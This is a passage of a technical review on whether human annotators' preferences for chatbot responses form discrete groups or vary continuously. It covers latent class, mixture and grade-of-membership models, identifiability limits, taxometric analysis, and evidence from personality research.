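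Preferences that vary along only a few dimensions can still form discrete groups. If a population has three groups, each with its own reward function, a low-rank model can use those three functions as its shared rewards and give each person a weight of one on their own group's function and zero on the others. In simulations by Bose and colleagues, nearly every user matched one of ten reward models at one setting, while more users mixed several models at other settings. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, also treat predefined groups as a special case of a low-rank model, in which a person's known characteristics determine their weights. To distinguish groups from continuous variation, a modeller therefore has to look at how people's weights are distributed, not just at the number of dimensions.

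### Small minorities

The main objection to continuous models is that a smooth distribution can hide a small group with sharply different preferences. Suppose 95% of annotators have weights on length centred on +1 and 5% have weights centred on −3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. A single bell curve fitted to all of them has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 1. It implies that about 0.3% of annotators have weights below −2, but the true figure is 4.9%.

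Partial pooling then carries this error into the estimates for individual people. If a member of the minority gives a few labels that point to a weight of −3, with a standard error of 1, the bell curve pulls the estimate up to about −1.1. The model still predicts that this person likes short answers, but much less than they do. Raj found that partial pooling made predictions worse for 28% of raters and warns that people with few ratings are pulled hardest. If those people are disproportionately from underrepresented groups, the method will serve these groups worse, so Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters.

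Defenders of continuous models reply that the problem comes from assuming a bell curve, and that a more flexible distribution can have a second peak. *MixDPO* cites a theorem by the economists Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train that, under mild conditions, choice models with randomly varying weights can approximate any model in which people choose the option they value most. One flexible distribution is a mixture of several bell curves. With the correct mixture of two in the example, the minority member's estimate would be about −2.9 instead of −1.1, because their labels would be much more probable under the smaller curve than under the larger one.

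*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mixture in a low-rank reward model. It also represents each user as a distribution instead of a single point, so the model can distinguish a user who is known to be average from one about whom it has little information.

This reply supports continuous models as a method, but it leaves open whether annotators form discrete groups. If the distribution fitted by a flexible model has a well-separated second peak, the people in it form a group, even if they also vary among themselves. Detecting that peak also takes data, and a sample of 1,000 annotators would include only 50 members of a 5% minority, each with perhaps a few dozen labels.

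A flexible distribution of weights also can't represent a minority's preferences if the shared rewards leave out what the minority cares about. For example, no set of weights on brevity and warmth can describe a person who mainly wants answers to respect religious law. Training chooses the shared rewards to predict everyone's labels, so with only six rewards, none may capture a preference held by 5% of annotators. Vodrahalli and colleagues dropped every category that applied to fewer than 1% of votes, which would remove a rare preference however strongly its holders felt.

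## The case that the difference is one of degree

Some researchers who fit discrete groups concede that preferences probably lie on a spectrum, while defenders of smooth distributions accept that there may be a second peak. A third, graded view builds on these concessions. It holds that a population can be more or less group-like, and that the answer can vary by question and even by person.

### Alike or varied, in kind or in amount

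In *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005) made this view precise. They start from existing categories, such as psychiatric diagnoses or attitude groups, and ask whether the members of each category are alike and whether the categories differ in kind or only in degree.

Two groups of annotators differ in degree when a single shift along one scale would turn one group's preferences into the other's. For example, one group might choose the longer answer 80% of the time for medical questions, 60% for recipes and 30% for jokes, while another chooses it 60%, 36% and 14% of the time. On the log-odds scale that the Bradley–Terry model uses, the second group is one unit lower for all three, so it likes length less. If its figures were 30%, 60% and 80% instead, the groups would differ in kind, because they would disagree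 about when length is a good thing and no single shift would turn one into the other.

Combining the two questions gives four possible structures.

| | Groups differ in amount | Groups differ in kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Members are alike** | Hybrid: a few fixed levels of liking for length | Category-like: a few distinct tastes, which all members of a group share exactly |
| **Members vary** | Dimension-like: slices of one continuous scale | Hybrid: a few distinct tastes, with variation among the people in each group |

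De Boeck and colleagues also treat category-likeness as a matter of degree and offer a formal way to measure it. They illustrate the method with personality disorders, attitudes to capital punishment and stages of children's cognitive development.

Separation, the distance between group centres divided by the spread within groups, shows how gradual the change can be. An example is two equal-sized groups whose weights on length follow bell curves with the same standard deviation.

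| Separation | Share of variation that lies between the groups | People nearer the other group's centre | Peaks in the combined distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 31% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 16% | 1 |
| 3 | 69% | 7% | 2 |
| 4 | 80% | 2% | 2 |
| 6 | 90% | 0.1% | 2 |

There is no row in the table at which groups begin. A second peak appears just above a separation of 2, but at exactly 2 the difference between the two groups already accounts for half the variation between people.

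The share of variation between groups is a poor measure by itself, though. If an analyst cuts a single bell curve at its mean, the difference between the two halves accounts for 64% of the variation, even though the curve contains no groups. Under De Boeck and colleagues' framework, these halves would count as dimension-like, because people vary within each half and the halves differ only in amount.

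### Groups with variation inside them

Borsboom and colleagues (2016), in *Kinds versus continua*, review two kinds of statistical model that have both categorical and continuous parts. One is the factor mixture model, in which each person belongs to one group but also has a position on a continuous dimension within it. For annotator i in group k, who chooses between responses A and B in pair j,

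log-odds of choosing A = ν_jk + λ_jk f_i, where f_i ~ N(α_k, ψ_k).

Here f_i is the annotator's position, such as how much they like length. The loading λ_jk is how strongly the choice depends on that position, and ν_jk is how far someone at position zero leans towards A. The positions in group k have mean α_k and variance ψ_k.

The likelihood now averages over positions as well as groups:

L = ∏_i Σ_k η_k ∫ [∏_j P(y_ij | f, k)] N(f; α_k, ψ_k) df,

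where η_k is again the group's share and y_ij is annotator i's label for pair j. If every ψ_k is zero, all members of a group have the same position and we are back at the latent class model. If there is only one group, we have an ordinary continuous model. And if ν and λ are the same in every group, the groups differ only in amount. (If ν varies freely between groups, the modeller has to fix each α_k by convention, because a change in one can cancel a change in the other.)

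The same annotators can fall into separate groups on one question but not on another. Suppose a new parent asks a model whether to have their baby baptised, and one response treats baptism as a religious duty while the other treats it as a family's choice. The weights annotators give to the religious answer are centred on +3 for 30% of them and on −2 for the other 70%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. A typical member of the smaller group picks the religious answer 95% of the time, compared with 12% for a typical member of the larger group. But the weight annotators give to a response's length follows the same bell curve in both groups, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

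Each of the simpler models misdescribes one of this population's two preferences. A single bell curve for religious preferences would put 32% of annotators within one unit of zero, where people have only a mild preference, but the true figure is under 2%. A latent class model with two groups would give everyone in a group the same taste for length, but someone one standard deviation below the mean picks an answer that is a unit longer 38% of the time, while someone one standard deviation above picks it 82% of the time. The modeller could add classes, such as religious people who like short answers and religious people who like long ones, but the split by length would divide a continuum. Conversely, Lubke and Neale warn that someone who fits only continuous models to a population with groups may find too many dimensions.

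### Shares in several types

The other hybrid, the grade-of-membership model, lets one person belong partly to several groups. *A grade of membership model for rank data* (Gormley and Murphy, 2009) applied it to Ireland's 1997 presidential election, in which voters ranked up to five candidates. Many people in an exit poll had put Mary McAleese first, Mary Banotti second and Adi Roche third. Gormley and Murphy imagine an electorate with two groups, one that supports McAleese and hardly anyone else, and another that favours Banotti and has some support for everyone except McAleese. A ballot with McAleese first and Banotti second fits neither group well, but makes more sense if the voter shares some preferences with each.

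In this model, person i has a share π_ik in each type k. The shares can't be negative and must sum to one. For a choice between two responses, the formula for rankings reduces to

P(i chooses A) = Σ_k π_ik σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B)).

A person with a share of 0.3 in a type makes, on average, 30% of their choices according to that type's tastes. If everyone has a share of one in a single type, the model becomes a latent class model. Wang, Matsueda and Erosheva (2015), in *A Variational EM Method for Mixed Membership Models with Multivariate Rank Data*, used a related model for Europeans' rankings of policies on drugs, alcohol and AIDS. They expected substantial differences within countries as well as between them.

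The personal weights in LoRe, the low-rank reward model of Bose and colleagues, meet the same two conditions, so they are shares too, and each shared reward can represent a type. With three shared rewards, the possible weights fill a triangle with a pure type at each corner and blends in between. Discrete groups would gather at the corners, while continuous variation would fill the middle. A reward model that counts as "continuous" can thus consist of a few types and a rule for blending them. (This doesn't apply to reward factorization, which allows negative weights.)

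Gormley and Murphy assume that people's shares in each type follow a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters determine how close people tend to be to belonging entirely to one type. With two types and the same parameter for both, 81% of people have a share of at least 0.9 in one type when the parameter is 0.1, compared with 41% at 0.5 and 0.2% at 5. A modeller could measure the degree of grouping by estimating this parameter, but Gormley and Murphy set it to 0.5 in advance and then check how much the choice matters. When annotators give only a few labels each, an assumption like this can strongly affect how grouped they appear.

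LoRe and the grade-of-membership model blend types differently. LoRe averages the types' rewards, so a person applies one compromise taste to every choice. The grade-of-membership model averages the types' choice probabilities, so a person acts like one type on some choices and another type on others. The difference is clearest when people choose among more than two responses, with each response's chance proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. Consider an annotator split equally between brevity and warmth who sees these three responses:

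| Response | Score for brevity | Score for warmth | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Warm | 0 | 10 | 5 |

A person who cared only about brevity would choose the balanced response about 2% of the time, as would a person who cared only about warmth. The grade-of-membership model therefore predicts about 2% for an annotator split between the two. Averaging the two people's rewards instead makes the balanced response that annotator's favourite, with a 58% chance of being chosen.

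### Continuous for some people, categorical for others

Borsboom and colleagues argue that kinds and continua are neither mutually exclusive nor the only possibilities. Some recent approaches imply that the same psychological trait can be continuous for some people and categorical for others. They treat symptoms or opinions as parts of a network that directly influence each other, rather than as signs of one hidden cause.

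*Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System* describes a simulation of this kind. When the connections between symptoms were weak, symptoms rose and fell gradually with stress. When the connections were stronger, tipping points appeared, and a small increase in stress could move the simulated person into a much more depressed state. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* makes the general point that the same psychological processes can behave like a continuous variable in some conditions and like a set of categories in others.

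A simple equation that physicists use for magnets produces both patterns. Let m be a person's overall leaning on a set of related opinions, from −1 to +1. Let h be the outside pressure on those opinions and J the strength with which they reinforce each other. Then

m = tanh(Jm + h).

If J is 0.5, changing the pressure from −0.1 to +0.1 moves the person's leaning from about −0.2 to +0.2. If J is 1.5, a pressure of +0.1 allows two stable leanings, about +0.89 and −0.80, and the person's history determines which one they have. A devout annotator's views on divorce, blasphemy and prayer may support each other strongly, while someone who rarely thinks about religion may hold the same views more loosely. In a population with both kinds of people, those with loosely held views would fill the middle of the scale, and the devout would mostly fall on either side of it.

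This is a plausible account of how religious opinions might work, but the simulation concerned depression, not preferences between responses. A network model that fit annotators' labels wouldn't confirm the account either, because, as *Mapping the dynamics of idiographic network models to the network theory* points out, researchers can estimate such a model without assuming that its variables affect each other. Borsboom and colleagues recommend following individuals over time and running experiments, but neither is possible with labels that each annotator gave in a single sitting.

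### Can a flexible model be wrong?

On the graded view, we expect that the same annotators can show a gap between groups on some questions, while their past labels still help predict their choices within each group. The other two views rule out this combination. If groups are strictly discrete, past labels can't improve our predictions once we know an annotator's group, and if variation is purely continuous, no question should reveal a gap between groups.

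In the baptism example, two annotators from the same religious group might each compare ten pairs in which one answer is a unit longer. If one chooses the longer answer nine times and the other three times, the first has about an 80% chance of choosing the longer answer next time, and the second about 40%. The two-group latent class model gives both the same chance.

The hybrid models also make different predictions from each other. Suppose one type picks religious answers 95% of the time and longer answers 80% of the time, while another picks religious answers 15% of the time and longer answers 40%. In a grade-of-membership model, someone with equal shares of the two types would pick religious answers 55% of the time and longer answers 60%. No mix of the two types would pick religious answers 95% of the time and longer answers only 40%. If many people did, the modeller would have to add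 a type or use a factor mixture model.

A factor mixture model, which combines groups, variation within them and partial membership, can fit almost any training labels, so a close fit is not evidence for it. It can never fit worse than the latent class and continuous models it contains, but BIC penalises its extra parameters. If the reward has ten weights that vary independently, a single bell curve needs 20 parameters, a latent class model with two groups needs 21, and two bell curves need 41. With 1,000 annotators, BIC would favour the two bell curves only if they raised the log-likelihood by about 70 over either simpler model. It would also count against the factor mixture model if the variance within groups were close to zero on every question, or if a second group didn't improve predictions for new annotators.

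A more serious problem is that models with different structures can make identical predictions. *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs* notes that many continuous models have statistically equivalent categorical or mixture alternatives. In *Dimensional Diagnosis* (2026), a book on personality and mental disorders, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues observe that statistical models can arrange psychiatric symptoms into dimensions, categories or combinations of the two. Gormley and Murphy explain that even the grade-of-membership model is equivalent to a latent class model with a separate class for every possible sequence of types. For an annotator with 20 labels and two types, that is 2²⁰ classes, or just over a million. No number of such labels could distinguish annotators who belong partly to each of two groups from annotators who each belong wholly to one of those million classes.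 The two-group description is easier to use, but that doesn't make it more accurate.

The general claim that grouping comes in degrees is very hard to refute, since only a population with no variation within groups, or no trace of groups, would contradict it. It is probably true, but a developer learns little from it without numbers. For example, a claim that annotators have a separation above 4 on religious prompts and below 1 on answer length could easily be false.

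## Whether choice data can tell groups from a continuum

A latent class model and a continuous model can both fit the same annotators' labels well, so a good fit doesn't show which structure is right. A researcher has to find where the two structures' predictions differ and collect enough suitable data to test them. This is hard with preference labels because many datasets record only which of two responses each annotator chose.

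### Groups fit a population that has none

K-means, a common algorithm that keeps members of each group as close as possible to the group's average, will sort annotators into groups even when the population has none. Suppose the weights annotators place on answer length follow a single bell curve centred on zero. Two groups, split at the mean, account for 64% of the variation in weights, four for 88% and eight for 97%. The four groups contain 16%, 34%, 34% and 16% of annotators, and an analyst could easily describe them as people who strongly dislike, mildly dislike, mildly like and strongly like long answers.

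Li and colleagues warned that in latent class models, too, the best-fitting mixing distribution can be a set of points even if preferences vary smoothly. Bruce Lindsay proved in 1983 that some such set always fits at least as well as any smooth curve, and that it needs no more points than there are distinct records in the data. If each annotator labels three similar pairs, the only possible records are zero, one, two or three choices of A, so four points are always enough. The likelihood depends on the mixing distribution only through the probabilities of those four records, and a few points can reproduce any probabilities that a curve can.

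Correlations between answers can't settle the matter either. In a latent class model, answers to two questions are related only because the groups differ on both. With two groups that make up shares η and 1 − η of the population, the covariance between answers to questions j and l is

cov(j, l) = η(1 − η) d_j d_l,

where d_j is the gap between the groups' average answers to question j. Now take a continuous model with one factor, a hidden dimension with a variance of 1. If a person's answer to question j rises by λ_j for each unit of the factor, the covariance is

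cov(j, l) = λ_j λ_l.

The two formulas agree for every pair of questions if λ_j = √(η(1 − η)) d_j. For example, if the average ratings of two groups of equal size differ by 2 points on one response and 1 point on another, the covariance is 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5. A single factor with loadings of 1 and 0.5 gives the same covariance.

For continuous answers such as ratings, models with K classes and K − 1 factors imply covariances with the same structure, a general result that Lubke and Neale (2006) credit to the statistician David Bartholomew in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*. As Molenaar and von Eye illustrated, an analyst who looks for factors in a population of six classes will probably find five that fit well. To tell the models apart, the analyst has to use the full set of answers rather than only their covariances, because well-separated groups also affect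 how lopsided the distribution is and how heavy its tails are.

### Peaks can mislead

Counting the peaks in a plot of annotators' preferences can miss groups. Two equal groups show only one peak until they are more than 2 standard deviations apart. A minority has to be further away to show its own peak, about 3.3 standard deviations if it contains 10% of annotators.

Researchers also have to estimate each annotator's weights from a limited number of labels, and the estimation errors can merge the groups' peaks into one. Suppose two equal groups have means that are three within-group standard deviations apart. If the standard deviation of the estimation error is 1.2 times the within-group standard deviation, the estimated weights will have a single peak.

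Two peaks can also appear where there are no groups. Suppose annotators' weights on length follow one bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3, and one response in every comparison is a unit longer than the other. About 23% of annotators choose the longer response more than 90% of the time, and another 23% choose it less than 10% of the time. Only 11% choose it between 40% and 60% of the time. A chart of these rates has a peak at each end because rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so moderately strong and very strong preferences in the same direction produce nearly the same rate.

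### Two populations with the same labels

A small example shows how much data it can take to distinguish groups from a continuum. In one population, half of the annotators choose A with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.4. In the other, the probability varies smoothly between annotators according to a Beta(3,2) distribution, which has a single peak at two-thirds. Both populations have a mean probability of 0.6 and a variance of 0.04.

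With one label per annotator, A gets 60% of the labels in both populations. With two labels per annotator on similar pairs, 40% of annotators in each population choose A twice, 40% choose it once and 20% never choose it. The chance that someone chooses A twice is the average of the annotators' squared probabilities of choosing A, which equals the squared mean plus the variance, or 0.36 + 0.04. Two populations with the same mean and variance therefore give the same results when each annotator provides only two labels.

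In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove a general version of this. If annotators judge the same pair twice, the researcher learns how much people's choice probabilities vary, but nothing more about the shape of the variation. The method compares the rate at which two people disagree with the rate at which one person changes their answer. In the example, these rates are 48% and 40%. The gap of eight percentage points shows that annotators have lasting differences, but it would be the same whether or not they form groups.

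The two-group and continuous models first make different predictions at three labels per annotator. The two-group model predicts that 28.8% of annotators choose A all three times and 33.6% choose it exactly twice, while the continuous model predicts 28.6% and 34.3%. A researcher would need about 10,400 annotators for the difference to reach two standard errors when comparing all four possible counts of A, from zero to three, and about 156,000 when comparing only the share who chose A every time.

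Longer records help much more than extra annotators do. The table gives the number of annotators needed for the same two-standard-error signal and each model's prediction for a person who has chosen A every time so far.

| Labels per annotator | Annotators needed | Chance of A next time, two groups | Chance of A next time, continuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No number is enough | 72% | 71% |
| 3 | 10,400 | 76% | 75% |
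| 5 | 750 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 80 | 80% | 87% |
| 20 | 20 | 80% | 92% |

In the population with two groups, nobody has more than an 80% chance of choosing A, so the prediction for someone's next choice can't rise above 80%, even if they have always chosen A. The continuum includes some people who almost always choose A, and someone who has chosen A 20 times in a row is probably one of them. This matters to developers because a model with two groups would keep underestimating how strongly such people prefer A.

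These numbers are optimistic because they assume the researcher already knows the groups' sizes and preferences. A latent class model that estimates them can imitate the continuum more closely. If it puts 57% of annotators at a probability of 0.77 and the other 43% at 0.37, it reproduces all four shares for three labels exactly, and adding annotators could not reveal the mistake. In general, K groups can exactly match any continuum on records of up to 2K − 1 similar labels. Matching five labels would take three groups, and matching twenty would take eleven. A researcher who needs eleven groups to fit a single preference has good reason to suspect a continuum.

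### Two options or three

The example used pairs that were all alike. Pairs that differ in many ways contain more information, but Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one choice between two responses per person still can't identify the mixing distribution. In their proof, half of the population has some set of weights and the other half has exactly opposite weights. Whatever the two responses are, one half's preference for A cancels the other half's preference for B, and A gets 50% of the choices. A population with no preferences would produce the same result.

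Choices among three responses can distinguish annotators with opposing tastes from annotators with no preference. Suppose the responses are long, medium and short, each one unit longer than the next. If half of annotators have a weight of +3 on length and half have −3, about 48% will choose the long response, 48% the short one and 5% the medium one. If nobody cares about length, each response will get a third of the choices. The medium response's share is lower in the first case because annotators with strong tastes in either direction rarely choose it.

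Chidambaram and colleagues then apply a theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which sets out when one choice per person from three or more options is enough to recover the whole mixing distribution. Rewards must be a weighted sum of known features, and extreme weights must be sufficiently rare. The features must also vary freely over a range that includes zero, and people's tastes must be unrelated to which responses they see.

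The requirement for varied features matters because, with only the three responses in the example, a bell curve of the right width would also give the medium response 5% of the choices. A researcher could rule out the bell curve only by changing the gaps in length and seeing how the shares change. The theorem also assumes infinitely many people, so it shows that the data contain the answer but not how many annotators are needed to find it.

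The researchers tested the idea on simulated users with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice between phrases describing a personality. When users chose between two phrases, the group models correctly predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of choices for the opposite personalities, compared with 50% for guessing. When users chose among three phrases, accuracy rose to 58.4% for both opposites but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third personality. Models trained with the users' true personalities got 76.0% and 77.3% for the two opposites, so the group models still missed most of the possible improvement.

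A developer can instead collect many varied two-way comparisons from each person and estimate each person's weights separately. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the number of distinct comparisons needed per person grows with the number of parameters in the reward. This makes the method infeasible for a reward with thousands of features. It is more realistic for a low-rank reward model with, for example, six shared rewards, but the result then applies only to differences that those six rewards can express.

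### When comparing models works

With richer data, a researcher can fit latent class, continuous and hybrid models and see which does best. Lubke and Neale tested this approach on simulated people who each answered ten questions on a continuous scale. They generated 100 datasets from each kind of population, usually with about 200 people per group, and placed the groups either 1.5 or 3 standard deviations apart, measured across all ten questions together. They compared the models using several criteria, including BIC and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalizes extra parameters less than BIC does.

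The table shows how often each criterion ranked the correct model first.

| True population | AIC, separation 1.5 | BIC, separation 1.5 | AIC, separation 3 | BIC, separation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, no shared factor within them | 11% | 0% | 12% | 97% |
| Two groups that differ only in their average position on one factor | 18% | 0% | 99% | 2% |
| Two groups with variation inside, which also answer particular questions differently | 52% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

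When the population had one continuous factor and no groups, BIC was correct in 93% of datasets and AIC in 33%. BIC's result is less impressive because it also tended to miss real groups. Increasing the sample to 1,000 people per group improved AIC's accuracy more than BIC's. For closely spaced groups like those in the table's last row, AIC was then correct in every dataset and BIC in only 10%.

Lubke and Neale are more optimistic than these percentages suggest, because they recommend considering several criteria together with the fitted models. For example, a model with two factors and no groups sometimes had the best BIC, but its factors had a correlation of about 0.95, a sign that there was really only one. Using all this evidence, they judge that 75 people per group are often enough at a separation of 1.5, and as few as 25 at a separation of 3. This advice is sensible, but it leaves much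 to the analyst's judgement, and an analyst who hopes to find groups may interpret the same evidence differently.

They warn most clearly against fitting only one kind of model. When they fitted only latent class models to data from people who varied along one continuous factor, a three-class model scored best on the criteria, and nothing in the output looked obviously wrong. Larger samples made this mistake worse. With 1,000 people in each of two groups that also varied internally, a researcher who considered only latent class models would have accepted four classes.

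The simulated answers also satisfied the models' assumptions, which real ones may not. If the distribution within a group is skewed, a model that assumes a bell curve may add another group to account for the long tail. Preference labels are also much coarser than answers on a continuous scale, but this doesn't make the task impossible. In a follow-up with five-point and yes-or-no answers, Lubke and Neale could still tell latent class models from factor models.

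### Results depend on the questions and the people

Even a sound method can give different answers for the same trait, depending on which questions researchers ask and whom they ask. In *Does nature have joints worth carving?*, Lubke and Miller (2015) make this point about psychiatric symptoms, where the answer depends on how common each symptom is and whether the sample comes from a clinic or the general population.

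The same problems apply to annotators. Suppose religious conviction follows a bell curve in the population, but a company recruits half its annotators through churches and half through a secular campaign group. The sample may have two clear peaks even though the population has one. A company that recruits only from universities could make the opposite mistake and miss a religious minority that does form a group.

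The choice of response pairs matters just as much. If 98% of annotators prefer the same response, a researcher learns little from that pair about how they differ. Pairs that vary only in length can separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones, but people with strong and very strong preferences for length will answer alike. To distinguish them, a researcher needs pairs in which the longer response is worse in some other way, such as being less clear. As the longer response gets worse, people with a weaker preference for length will switch to the shorter one first.

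### How taxometric analysis works

In taxometric analysis, the researcher looks for patterns that two groups would produce and a continuum would not, instead of choosing between complete statistical models by how well they fit. The psychologist Paul Meehl and colleagues began developing the method in the 1960s, and Meehl applied it to the question of whether vulnerability to schizophrenia is a distinct category. *Taxometric Analysis* (Ruscio and Wang, 2022) describes the main procedures.

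All of them start with several indicators, which are separate measures of the same trait. For length preferences, one indicator could be how many times an annotator chose the longer response in ten medical comparisons, and others could be similar counts for recipes, jokes and programming questions. The researcher then applies three procedures.

1. MAMBAC, short for "mean above minus below a cut", sorts people by one indicator and cuts the list in two at a series of points. At each cut, the researcher calculates how much the average on another indicator differs between the people above and below. If there are two groups, the difference is largest near the cut that best separates them. With a continuum, it is smallest near the middle and rises towards the ends.
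2. MAXEIG, short for "maximum eigenvalue", also sorts people by one indicator, then moves along the list in overlapping windows. In each window, the researcher measures how strongly the remaining indicators are related. Two groups produce a peak where the window contains a mixture of both, while a continuum produces a fairly flat line.
3. L-Mode combines all the indicators into one factor score per person and plots the distribution. Two groups should give two peaks and a continuum one.

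The covariance formula for two groups explains the peak in MAXEIG. If two indicators are unrelated within each group and the groups are 2 points apart on both, the covariance in a window with equal numbers from each group is 0.25 × 2 × 2, or 1. It falls to 0.09 × 2 × 2, or 0.36, in a window with nine members of one group for each member of the other, and to zero in a window with only one group.

Early users judged these curves by eye, which left plenty of room for wishful thinking. Researchers now simulate two sets of comparison data, one with two groups and the other with a continuum. Both match the real sample in its size, the distribution of each indicator and the correlations between indicators. By default, Ruscio and Wang's software draws 100 samples of each kind and runs the same procedures on them. The researcher then calculates the comparison curve fit index (CCFI):

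CCFI = D_cont / (D_cont + D_group),

where D_cont is the typical distance between the real curve and the curve for simulated continuous data, and D_group is the distance from the curve for simulated groups. If the distances are 0.06 and 0.02, the index is 0.75, which favours groups. A value near 0 favours a continuum. Ruscio and Wang recommend averaging the index over several procedures and drawing no conclusion from values close to 0.5. In simulations, treating everything from 0.4 to 0.6 as ambiguous removed most errors.

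Ruscio and Wang recommend using the method with at least 300 people. The smaller group should include at least 50 people and at least 10% of the sample. Each indicator should have at least four ordered values, and the groups should differ on it by at least 1.25 standard deviations. Exceeding one of these thresholds can make up for missing another. A single preference label has only two values, and groups that choose A 80% and 40% of the time differ on it by just 0.9 standard deviations. Summing ten such labels into each indicator raises the difference to 2.8 standard deviations.

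Correlations between indicators should also be no higher than 0.3 within each group, which could be a problem for groups whose members vary a lot. If some people in a group like length more than others on every topic, scores for recipes and jokes will be correlated within the group, which makes MAXEIG's peak harder to see.

A result in favour of groups can't establish that members of a group are alike, because the method counts two groups with variation inside them as categorical. It also can't establish that a population has five types, because the method compares a continuum with exactly two groups. The index is relative, so it returns a number even if neither kind of simulated data resembles the real annotators.

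Stamovlasis, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2018), in *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis*, show why taxometric analysis is still worth running as a check. They used latent class analysis to sort children by their understanding of science topics, including the shape of the Earth. They expected taxometric analysis to confirm that there were distinct classes, since children who hold the scientific view should differ in kind from those who don't, but the results were ambiguous. If they had run only the latent class analysis, they could have reported distinct kinds of understanding without any sign that the evidence was weak.

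### What a fair test needs

To test fairly whether annotators form groups, a developer needs to record who gave each label and collect many labels from each person. For each preference of interest, twenty comparisons that vary the same feature would be a reasonable minimum. A developer with a fixed budget should usually collect more labels from each annotator rather than recruit more annotators, unless the sample would then be too small to include minorities.

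Annotators should repeat some comparisons, ideally several days later, so that researchers are less likely to mistake memory of earlier choices for a stable preference. Annotators should also be able to say that they have no preference because, as Saravanan and colleagues show, forced choices hide indifference. Some comparisons should include three responses, with differences of several sizes between them. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) suggests using the time each choice takes as further evidence when a dataset doesn't identify its annotators.

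The researcher should then fit latent class, continuous and hybrid models to the same labels and compare how well they predict labels left out of the fit. Annotators with extreme records deserve particular attention, because group and continuous models often make different predictions for them. Repeating the analysis on annotators simulated from each type of model, with the same number of labels as the real ones, would also show how often it identifies the correct type.

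No dataset can prove that the members of a group are exactly alike, because a narrow enough bell curve around each group's centre would predict almost the same labels. A researcher can, however, estimate the separation between groups and give a margin of error.

Such a study could collect fewer labels than MultiPref, which has around 40,000. With 500 annotators, a group that made up 10% of the population would have about 50 members in the sample, the minimum that Ruscio and Wang recommend. If each annotator made ten comparisons on each of four topics and later repeated ten of the 40, the study would collect 25,000 labels.

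## Evidence from personality, economic and consumer research

Psychologists have mostly found continuous variation in personality and mental health, while some economists have found that a few types describe how people share money. Both fields often collect far more answers per person than annotators give, but neither studies preferences between chatbot responses.

### Taxometric studies

*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 results from 183 articles that used taxometric analysis. The researchers classified each result by its comparison curve fit index, counting values below 0.45 as support for a continuum and values above 0.55 as support for groups. About 76% of the results favoured a continuum, 17% favoured groups and 8% were ambiguous. None of the 17 subject areas clearly favoured groups overall, and normal personality was among the most clearly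 continuous.

*Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology*, an earlier review by Haslam, Holland and Kuppens (2011), reported a higher share of categorical findings, 38.9% of 311 results from 177 articles. Much of the gap comes from older studies, in which researchers judged the curves by eye instead of calculating the index. In the 2020 data, 57.8% of results without the index were categorical, compared with 16.7% of those with it. In a regression controlling for subject area, Haslam and colleagues found that the odds of a dimensional result were 4.88 times as high in studies with the index. The 2011 review had estimated that only 14% of results would be categorical without such distortions.

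Taxometric studies could miss small groups. The median sample had about 965 people, so a group that made up 2% of the population would have contributed only about 19, well short of the 50 that Ruscio and Wang recommend. Haslam and colleagues report that results were no more categorical in larger samples or in samples of patients, in which mental disorders are common. This suggests that the studies did not miss groups of moderate size, but it is weaker evidence about very small ones.

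Taxometric analysis can also find groups that don't exist. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of autism, ADHD, dyslexia and language impairment. Studies of ADHD and language impairment as disorders favoured a continuum, while all four studies of autism as a disorder favoured a distinct category. But all four had, to some degree, mixed people from different sources, such as patients and the general population. Across the review, 65% of analyses with evident or suspected mixing found categories, compared with 15% of the others.

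To test how much mixing samples can mislead, the researchers simulated a trait that varied continuously. They drew 1,000 people from the general population and added 1,000 from the top 1% of the trait. In 1,000 repetitions, the index never fell below 0.80, which would normally count as strong evidence of groups. Gaussian mixture models, which describe a population as a sum of bell curves, also wrongly indicated groups. When all 2,000 people came from the general population, the mixture models correctly selected a single bell curve and the median index fell to 0.47.

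That value is still ambiguous, and in some samples the index rose above 0.55. In earlier simulations the method was 99.4% accurate, so it seems to be less reliable for some kinds of data. Toffalini and colleagues suspect that strong correlations between their simulated measures caused the problem. Both errors create false groups, so they don't undermine the finding that most traits are continuous. They do weaken the case that autism is a distinct category. It was one of six psychological conditions that Haslam and colleagues had listed as plausible categories.

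Samples of annotators carry the same risk, as in the earlier example of a company that recruits through churches and a secular campaign group. Adding extra members of a minority to a general sample could also create false groups, even though it is a sensible way to learn what they want.

### The dispute over four personality types

Most psychologists describe personality with five continuous traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. In 2018, Martin Gerlach and colleagues reported at least four personality types in questionnaires from more than 1.5 million people. According to *On “New” Personality Types* (Ones and Wiernik, 2019), Gerlach's team fitted Gaussian mixture models to people's scores on the five traits, and the usual criteria suggested 13 clusters. Such methods often produce false clusters, so the team compared the density of people in each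 cluster with the density in randomised data. Only four clusters were denser than expected.

People in the "average" cluster score near the mean on all five traits. "Role models" score low on neuroticism and fairly high on most other traits, while "reserved" people score low on neuroticism and openness. "Self-centred" people are extraverted but score low on openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The differences between clusters are modest. Ones and Wiernik point out that all four cluster centres lie within one standard deviation of the population mean on every trait, and that people within each cluster differ substantially.

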